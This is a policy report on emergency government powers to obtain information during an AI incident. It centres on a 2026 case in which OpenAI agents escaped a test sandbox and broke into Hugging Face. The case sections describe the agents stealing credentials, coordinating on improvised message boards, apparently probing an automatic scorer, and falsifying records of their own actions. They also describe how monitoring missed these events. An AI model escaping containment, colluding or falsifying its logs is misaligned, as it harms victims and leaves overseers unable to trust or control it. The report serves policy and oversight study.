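# Emergency powers to obtain information and system access in an AI crisis

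## What is an emergency information power, and what would an authority need to learn?

An emergency information power is a legal power to demand information, access or testimony quickly because a serious incident is happening or an authority fears one. In artificial intelligence, the demand would usually go to a developer, the organisation that trains an AI model, or to an operator, the organisation that runs an AI system in its own service, whether or not it trained the model. These two hold most of the relevant facts. When an AI system breaks into someone's computers, the victim can see the damage, but the system's instructions, the full record of its actions and the model itself are on company machines.

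Governments also get information through routine reporting duties and voluntary access, which differ from emergency powers in who acts first and who can refuse. A routine reporting duty is a standing legal requirement to report defined incidents, or to publish safety information, without being asked. The developer judges whether an event meets the definition, then sends what the statute lists by the statute's deadline. Under voluntary access, a developer agrees to open a model or its records to outsiders, often to a safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The developer can refuse, set the terms or withdraw. Under an emergency information power, the authority decides what to ask and when, and a developer that refuses breaks the law.

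A shutdown order differs from an information power because it changes what a system does and may give the authority no information. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House introduced on 23 July 2026, would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Such orders secure information only if they include a duty to report or a preservation duty, which is a duty not to delete or alter evidence such as logs or a model version. Preservation matters because engineers who stop a system in a hurry can easily erase the record of what it was doing.

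An emergency information power can reach five kinds of material:

- Incident reports, the written accounts of what happened. The developer or operator usually writes them, though a victim will have its own.
- Logs, the stored records of what a system received, produced and did, and of who used it. Whoever runs the system holds them; cloud companies and victims hold the logs of their own machines.
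- Evaluation results, the findings of tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. The developer holds most of these and outside testers hold some.
- The model, or its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Normally only the developer has them, and it guards them closely, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.
- Staff testimony, which covers what engineers and managers know but may never have written down. Only the people themselves hold it.

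### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, models belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the fullest account with dates. OpenAI was running the models as AI agents, systems that take a series of actions, such as running code or using accounts, with little human direction. Their tasks came from ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had confined the agents to sandboxes, computing environments cut off from the internet. The agents could still reach Artifactory, a program that fetched software packages for them.

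On 8 July agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory and reached the public internet, where they began searching Hugging Face for material related to their tasks. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to a message board that the agents had improvised inside Artifactory. Between 11 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale in a version with its safeguards on, and an internal research model, which took most of these actions.

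Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice that an autonomous agent had got into part of its production systems. The company announced the intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, and said it had told law enforcement. It did not know which model had powered the attack. It offered two possibilities, a commercial model whose restrictions someone had defeated or an openly downloadable model with no restrictions, but both turned out to be wrong.

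OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged odd activity on the company's internal systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, still unaware of any link to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack, and its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI learned from this exchange that its agents were probably the intruders, twelve days after they had reached the internet and a week after the break-in had ended.

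On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) told the public about the attack. A week later it added that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. It is less clear what OpenAI told the government. Sources told Reuters that the FBI knew of the attack before OpenAI noticed its own part in it (*OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say*, 2026). When The National (2026) asked on 23 July whether OpenAI had reported the matter to federal authorities, the FBI declined to comment and OpenAI did not reply.

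### Questions for the first hours

An official who heard about such an event on its first day would want a few answers, mostly to decide whom to warn and what to cut off.

| Question | Who could answer it | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|---|
| Is it still going on? | The victim for its own systems; the developer or operator for the machines the agents run on | Live logs, staff on call |
| Which model is it, and what were its instructions? | The developer or operator | Logs of the run, evaluation settings |
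| What did it reach? | Each victim, and the developer | The victim's access logs, the agents' own logs |
| Are there copies, of the model or of what it took? | The developer for the weights; hosting companies for stolen files | Storage and transfer records |
| Who else is exposed? | The developer, cloud companies, the makers of any flawed software | Outbound network logs, customer lists |

In July no single party could have answered all of these questions. On the first, Hugging Face could truthfully have told an official that the attack was over, because the agents had lost their access to Hugging Face by 16 July. But the attack continued inside OpenAI, where on 19 July agents took administrator control of a cluster of the company's machines and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

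Only OpenAI could say which models were involved. It first told the public that they were GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", and did not explain until a week later that the second was a research prototype it had never meant to release.

The question about copies was hard to answer. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work with that family of research models and locked down the weights. It then found one more saved version, in light use, and shut that down on 29 July, ten days after the first alert. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model had also found key material and code that the earlier agents left in Artifactory's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. An authority that asked only about the model that had attacked Hugging Face would have missed the other model's access.

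One of the other victims was a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. This became public on 28 July, when Modal's technology chief confirmed it to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

People drew up much longer lists at the time. On 10 August, Casar (2026) and 28 other members of the US House sent OpenAI 23 numbered questions. A few need answers in the first hours, such as which models took part and whether other users of the flawed software remained at risk. Most concern blame and prevention, such as whether anyone had warned the company or how it had classified the models under its own safety rules. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, ask a similar mix of questions, including how hard the sandbox had been to escape and how quickly OpenAI had alerted those affected. An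 authority can wait weeks for most of these answers, but not to find out whether stolen credentials still work.

### Why hours matter

Arnold and Llerena think that many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, may allow relaxed reporting timelines so that engineers can concentrate on containment. A bare notice could come first, and a fuller report could follow later, or sooner if officials ask for it. This is sensible for the long lists but fits the short one less well, because the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems got worse three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed its breach.

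A demand for information on 16 July might have helped, but an official would first have needed to know whom to ask. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, later wrote that his company had suspected a frontier lab, meaning a developer of models at or near the highest capability of the time (Fox Business, *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*). That suspicion did not identify one firm, so the useful demand would have gone to every such developer at once, asking each to search its logs for traffic to Hugging Face on the relevant days. A power that requires grounds for suspecting a particular company would not have allowed this.

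Evidence can also be lost over time. According to its own timeline (quoted at length in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*), Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruder's actions. It could do so because its staff, while fighting off the intrusion, had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents were using as a base. OpenAI's responders wiped and rebuilt compromised machines. Any competent team would do the same to get intruders out, but wiping machines can destroy evidence, so a duty to preserve it should apply early.

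### What the developer itself may not know

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem sooner. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting internet access it should not have had. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed Artifactory, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and patched it, and testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents were communicating with one another. Different teams held the relevant facts, but nobody had put them together. If an official had asked OpenAI's leadership on 6 July whether any agents were out of control, the leaders might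 have honestly but mistakenly said no.

OpenAI had long used software to check its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but mainly in internal coding work and much less in research. It estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

Even complete records take time to read. OpenAI invited three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. The researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They had to rely on other AI agents for much of the reading, and they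 describe those agents' judgement as unreliable. Many transcripts had small gaps, and in a few places agents had falsified the record of their own actions. Despite these limits, the researchers reached a different conclusion from both companies, which had concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the main aim seemed to be learning how the automatic scorer worked.

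An authority would need tools to analyse an attack, as well as legal powers. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to an open model on its own machines and, within hours, finished work that it would have expected to take days.

### What requests without compulsion produced

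The METR and Redwood study had close to the best access that a voluntary arrangement can provide. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited the researchers back to see more. But OpenAI also set the limits. The agreed period, 26 June to 13 July, left out both the first message boards in May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The researchers could not run the main model, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, although they wrote that they had disclosed any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that fear of discouraging companies from making such invitations had influenced some of their drafting choices. They stand by their findings, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would not have had that worry.

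Others asked for information voluntarily. Fortune (2026) reported that Delangue requested the agents' logs with sensitive parts removed. The leaders of the House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing on 31 July, in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). In September outside researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, asked the company when it had learned of such activity and whether it had kept anything from METR and Redwood. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees had told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. An authority might be able to settle that dispute by taking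 testimony, but not by examining logs.

OpenAI answered the House members' letter on 31 August, a week after their deadline. In a follow-up on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had still not released the logs and that its reply did not name any government agency it had informed. More than seven weeks after the models took credentials and data, Casar's list of unanswered questions included what had happened to them.

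## What do routine incident-reporting duties already provide?

Routine reporting duties can give an authority its first news of an incident, but the three US state reporting laws would rarely do so before someone has died or been hurt. California's SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but state officials considered the break-in to fall short of the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. European and Chinese rules, and a bill before the US Congress, would produce some reports sooner.

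### One definition in three states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires incident reports from frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Operators that run someone else's model and victims don't have to report, although any member of the public may. New York's RAISE Act (amended to its final form by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*) and Illinois's SB 315 (the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) keep this scope and nearly the same wording.

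In all three states a developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone or something gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
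- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only deception counts without any harm. The states differ more on timing and penalties.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
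|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| First report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
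| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three laws also set a shorter deadline when a critical safety incident puts someone in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of learning of the danger. This rule provides poor early warning because, unless the model has deceived its developer, an event counts as a critical safety incident only once someone has been hurt or the damage is enormous.

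The penalties apply only to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under these laws if they fail to do so. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

The required report is short. Each state's reporting form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more afterwards may amend its report but does not have to. Large developers must also report to the state, normally every three months, with a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. Those summaries could give officials some idea, before anything goes wrong, of what a company runs internally.

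California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it gets, but SB 53 gives it no right to ask for more. In New York and Illinois, large developers must name three contacts. The main contact is responsible for receiving government inquiries, but the laws do not require that person to answer them. New York goes a little further because its office may consider extra reporting rules, including rules on information after a critical safety incident. If the office used that authority well, a developer might have to send New York a proper second report.

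### Europe and China

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) treats the Article 55 duty as separate from the one in Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring.

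Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" and sets no number of days. The numbers come from the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), GPAI being general-purpose AI. A developer that signs the Code agrees to send its first report within:

- two days, for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days, for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the removal of a model's weights, by the model itself or by anyone else;
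- ten days, for a death;
- fifteen days, for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

The reporting deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The first report must name the model and the victims, give the dates, and describe the harm, the chain of events and the evidence of the model's role. It must also cover the developer's response and any actions it recommends to the authorities. An analysis of the root cause can come later. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. It must keep the documentation it gathers for at least five years, but this duty would not stop an engineer from wiping a machine before anyone had copied its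 logs.

Signing the Code of Practice is optional, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's own definition of a serious incident covers harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property and the environment, but does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A developer that had not signed could therefore argue that a theft of model weights was not yet reportable if it had hurt nobody so far. Serious violations of the Act can cost a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. After a report, the Commission can use separate powers to demand more information.

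China's deadlines are the shortest, although its regulators wrote them for cybersecurity in general. Under measures of the Cyberspace Administration of China, in force since 1 November 2025, most companies that run networks must report a cybersecurity incident of at least the "relatively major" grade to the provincial cyberspace authority within four hours. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. The first report covers the affected system, the time and type of incident, the harm and the company's response. The company can add the likely cause, leads on the attacker and the steps it took to protect the scene once it has those details. A fuller report is due within 30 days after the response ends. The grade depends on factors such as how many people the incident affects, how much money it costs and how sensitive any stolen data is. A company would probably have to report the theft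 of model weights only if the authorities regarded the weights as important data or the theft did enough damage.

### Two bills in Congress

The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced on 25 June 2026, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovery. The Commerce Department would decide which models the law covered and, after consulting developers and other experts, how serious an event must be to require a report. The department would have to report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders within 48 hours. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) mentions no power for the department to ask follow-up questions.

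Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack. The bill defines a critical safety incident much more broadly than state laws do. Whether or not anyone was hurt, it would count unauthorised access to weights, loss of control of a model, and a model's deception of its developer outside a test designed to elicit it. Any developer that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model would have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in a draft from early June. The bill would also override the incident-reporting rules in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

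The reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill requires them to contain only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether internal use was involved, and leaves anything else to later regulations. The Under Secretary could not subpoena anyone or demand documents, and the bill provides no money for the office. Yet the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to base that finding on what the developer had chosen to send, or on outside reviewers. The bill requires continuing outside review only for the very largest developers, roughly five companies.

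### A copied model

Suppose that in 2027 an AI agent doing ordinary coding work at a large developer copies a frontier model's weights to a rented server outside the company. Staff discover the copy 24 hours later and immediately recognize what it is. The developer does business in all the places above and has signed the European Code. In one version, nobody is hurt. In the other, criminals use the copy to attack a hospital on day 10, a patient dies, and the developer learns of it the same day. The table counts days from the moment of copying and assumes that each bill has become law without the other.

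| Rule | First report if nobody is hurt | What the death on day 10 adds | What the first report contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | None required | Report by day 25, or day 11 if more lives are in imminent danger | Date, why it qualifies, short statement, whether internal use was involved |
| New York | None required | Report by day 13, or day 11 if more lives are in imminent danger | As in California |
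| Illinois | None required | Report by day 13, or day 11 if more lives are in imminent danger | As in California |
| EU Code | Day 6 | A ten-day limit for the death, ending on day 20 | Dates, harm, victims, chain of events, model, evidence of its role, response, advice to authorities |
| China | Four hours after discovery, if the incident is graded at least "relatively major" | Possibly a higher grade | System affected, time, type, harm, response; cause and leads can follow |
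| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Day 4 | No new deadline for the same incident | Date, why it qualifies, whether internal use was involved |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Day 8, if Commerce's thresholds cover it | Depends on Commerce's thresholds | An account of the security breach |

The main weakness is that the states' first column is blank. In the days after the copying, officials could still warn hospitals or ask the hosting company to seize the server. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would not expire until three days after the patient's death.

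A developer might have to report earlier if the agent had hidden the transfer from the company's monitors. That could count as deception, which would bring the deadline forward to day 4 in New York and Illinois and to day 16 in California. But the developer would first have to conclude that the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. A lawyer could also argue that weights worth more than $1 billion were lost property, since all three states count intangible property. The developer would still have its own copy, though, and little reason to make this argument against itself.

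SB 53 uses a slightly wider definition in its whistleblower chapter, where the theft of model weights counts if it causes death, injury, or damage to or loss of property. Using that definition for incident reports would help in some cases, but it probably still wouldn't cover a stolen copy that had not yet caused any harm.

### What the developer decides and what it leaves out

All these duties depend on the developer's judgement. If its staff wrongly decide that an event does not qualify, the authority receives no report and does not know to ask about the event. New York and Illinois make this a little less subjective by requiring a developer to report once it knows enough to support a reasonable belief that a qualifying event has occurred. An attorney general could later show that the developer had known enough, but would need the developer's own records to do so.

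Illinois will have independent auditors from 2028, with access to all the material they reasonably need. They will check compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks and transparency, not its section on incident reports. An auditor could find that a company's procedure for spotting incidents was poor without checking whether the company had reported the incidents it spotted. The state receives a copy of the audit report redacted by the developer.

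Testing makes it harder to judge whether an incident must be reported. The American exclusion covers only deception in a test designed to bring out deception. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, and METR and Redwood later found that a few of them had falsified the record of their own actions. That might have counted as deception outside such a test, but it would have been reportable only if it also showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. In Europe, the AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market, whereas signatories of the Code promise to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". A developer that followed only the Act might have reported very little about a research prototype like the one that took most of the actions against Hugging Face.

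Even a prompt and honest report leaves most of an official's first questions unanswered. The American forms do not cover whether the incident is still going on, what the agent reached, whether copies exist or who else is exposed. The European report covers more, including the victims and the model, and the Commission has published a template to make such reports consistent (MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*). But developers report to the best of their knowledge and may mark details as not yet known, which in the first week could include nearly everything important.

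### Would tighter duties be enough?

There is a good case for fixing these duties before creating new powers. A developer's engineers can explain an incident far faster than officials could work it out from thousands of raw transcripts, and a clear duty to report works even if no one in government suspects the company. The remedies are also fairly simple: removing the requirement of death or injury, shortening California's 15-day deadline, and requiring a second report. OpenAI itself said in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, calls the law a critical first step and says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

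The events at OpenAI support a wider definition of loss of control. If the unauthorised internet access that an OpenAI team noticed in late May had counted as loss of control, the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would have required a report more than five weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill should specify whether leaving a test environment is loss of control, because a reporting duty could do the most good in such cases.

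Shorter reporting deadlines would have helped much less. OpenAI told the public a day after linking its agents to the attack, sooner than the FRONTIER Act or the European Code would have required, but the break-in was already over. A deadline that starts with discovery does not make a company discover an incident sooner, and may reward one that monitors its agents badly. The European Code partly addresses this by having signatories look for incidents in police reports, the press and social media. But OpenAI had evidently seen Hugging Face's announcement by 17 July and still did not suspect its own agents. A direct demand from an authority that OpenAI search its logs would have been harder to overlook.

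A wider definition would also make follow-up questions more important. If every escape from a test environment were reportable, the recipient might get many short reports, mostly about agents that did no harm. OpenAI's May sighting would have looked like one of these. To tell it apart, an official would have had to get answers from the company about how the agent got out, whether others could do the same, and who was using the message board.

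A required second report would help if the authority knew in advance what to ask, but in July the useful questions kept changing, from whose agents were involved to whether a second model had used the same stolen keys. New York could turn part of its routine reporting duty into an emergency information power by writing rules that let its office put such questions to a developer and set a deadline for the answers, if its rule-making authority extends that far.

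California used a different law to seek information from OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then served the company with an investigative subpoena to compel more detail about the security of its models (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Bonta announced the subpoena about ten weeks after OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack. In November the state sued the company (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

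## What does voluntary testing by safety institutes provide?

Voluntary testing gives a government specialists who already know a developer's models and staff, which would be very useful on the first day of an incident. But it does not give the government a right to learn what happened. OpenAI had a testing agreement with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In its August reply to House members, OpenAI did not name any agency it had told about the break-in, though it may have told CAISI privately.

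### What the institutes receive and return

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a separate agreement with each developer. Anthropic and OpenAI made agreements in 2024 that continue under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

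These agreements let CAISI test a model before and after its public release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure its full ability. Testing can take place on classified systems and include experts from other agencies. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST expects the work to prompt voluntary improvements to the products and to show the government what the models can do. Its announcement sets no minimum testing time, lists no documents that a developer must hand over, and does not specify who decides what CAISI may publish.

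Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical specialists and also tests models before release. Some of its findings become public. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) describes AISI's finding that Anthropic's Mythos model could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people 20 hours. Such testing also carries risks. In July 2026, a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project during an AISI test.

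On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Parliament that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to spot risks early and check safeguards. In his statement (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*), he gave no results and did not say how long AISI had for the tests or whether Google had supplied a version without safeguards.

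Secrecy terms could matter a great deal in a crisis. Suppose CAISI found that a model was unusually good at stealing credentials, and the model then attacked a company. The victim could use that finding, but CAISI might need the developer's permission to share it if their agreement limited how CAISI could use its results. An emergency exception, agreed in advance, would solve this problem, and a developer might well accept one.

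### A second American channel

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, directed agencies to design another voluntary arrangement. A developer would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The arrangement covers models with advanced hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. The order includes conditions on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure, and states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing.

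The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The review applies only to closed models, which their developers control tightly, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). It excludes open models, such as those Meta and Nvidia are developing.

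It is also hard to know how voluntary the American system is, though the White House calls participation voluntary. In June the administration asked OpenAI to limit a coming release. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By then, Anthropic had withdrawn access to two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a Commerce Department directive. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report that the government must now approve the lists of outside partners who get early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

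A developer that expects this sort of pressure may hand over a lot without a legal order. But the pressure helps only those the White House wants to help. A state emergency office, a foreign government or a hacked company couldn't rely on it.

### Britain's trouble in September

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep the new models from Britain's AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official told Politico that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

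Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), which draws on British newspapers, describes an order rather than a request. Butcher adds that the order led Anthropic to restrict access to another model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The US administration had reversed its decision by 11 October, after lobbying by Narayan. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent weeks working with the developers and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release.

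These accounts differ on whether Britain lost its early access or only came close, but in both, AISI needed consent from the US government as well as the developers. Once the new models were on sale, AISI could presumably use them as any customer could, but only with the safeguards on and at a time when attackers could use them too. The question of who should go first also arose in a fairly calm month. If an American model had been attacking British hospitals, US officials might have been quicker to share, or much more anxious to control what left the country.

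### What an institute would have on the first day

An institute that had already tested a developer's models would start an investigation with some useful material, though little of it would concern the incident itself.

| Material | What the institute may already have | What it would still have to request |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Nothing | The developer's account of events |
| Logs | Records of its own tests | Logs of the incident and of real use |
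| Evaluation results | Its own results for the versions it tested | The developer's internal results, and anything on other versions |
| The model | Perhaps continued access to a version it tested | The version involved, with its settings |
| Staff testimony | Contacts who will take a call | Answers that someone is obliged to give |

The institutes' staff are probably the most valuable thing that voluntary testing provides. Few officials elsewhere in government could read an agent's transcript and judge whether its behaviour was unusual. Narayan told Parliament that AISI is already helping to plan how the British government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Existing secure systems would also save time, because officials would not have to arrange security clearances during an attack.

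Earlier test results could help investigators narrow down which models might be behind an attack. In July, an institute with results for several developers' models could have identified which were capable of the attack on Hugging Face, and therefore which developers to contact first. Tests with the safeguards off would have been the best guide, because OpenAI had also switched some of them off. But only logs could have shown that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, since test results show only what a model can do.

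Voluntary testing is weakest on internal models, like the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The 30 days in the American framework are counted back from a planned release to trusted partners, so they never begin for a model with no planned release. The framework would let a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered, but wouldn't require it to ask. CAISI has tested unreleased models, presumably ones that their developers chose to submit. An institute could therefore have tested a company's products thoroughly and still know nothing about an internal model that is causing harm.

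Some developers have no agreement. Meta had not signed up to the American reviews by 24 June 2026, when Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was pressing it to do so. This matters less once an open model is released, because an institute can download and test it without asking anyone. But the institute would have had no early warning, and whoever was running the model would hold the logs of an attack.

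### Would compulsion drive out cooperation?

British ministers worry that a law could end the access they have. On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that a legal step would be dangerous if Britain "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, and said that no country could pass such a law alone. Officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created, according to a Guardian report relayed in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could…’* (Constantin, 2026).

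The argument for this is reasonable. Britain has no developer of general-purpose frontier models, and an American company that gives AISI an early version of a model with the safeguards off is doing it a favour. A company that resented a new law could stop sharing early versions, launch later in Britain, or pass every question to its lawyers. Even if a statute required the company to hand over a model, testers would need help from its engineers to get the most out of an unfamiliar system, and the law can't easily make those engineers helpful.

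Ball and Frazier doubt that existing US law lets the president force developers into a review, and they propose a short, voluntary testing period. If CAISI found a serious hacking risk, it would tell the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, which could then help likely victims prepare. Developers would agree because they would prefer a short test to a mandatory regime or to headlines about a company that skipped testing before a wave of attacks. But if the government were careless with what it learned, developers might decide that cooperation led to leaks, and stop.

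The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has gathered evidence on how companies react to regulation. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each model reached Europe later than the United States, or never reached it, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason. Companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

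The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases across the two markets to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Meta had the highest rates, at about 15% in the UK and 26% in the EU. The UK never waited for the top-ranked model on a widely used capability index. The EU waited once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, although developers there could build on the model from the start.

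Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites the 7% figure as evidence that "regulatory friction" is already delaying British access. The study gives her argument only modest support. It suggests that companies hold products back when they are unsure how a law applies to them, and a vague emergency power might have the same effect. But delays became rarer over time, perhaps because regulators explained how the data rules applied, and GovAI found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026. The study also measured when products went on sale, not when government testers got early access, and it attributed none of the delays to a power to demand information in an emergency.

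The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, but their data ended before the Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026. Releases since then will better show whether developers avoid a market where an authority can compel answers. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. That fits the events of September, when British testers had trouble getting the models even though Britain had passed no AI law.

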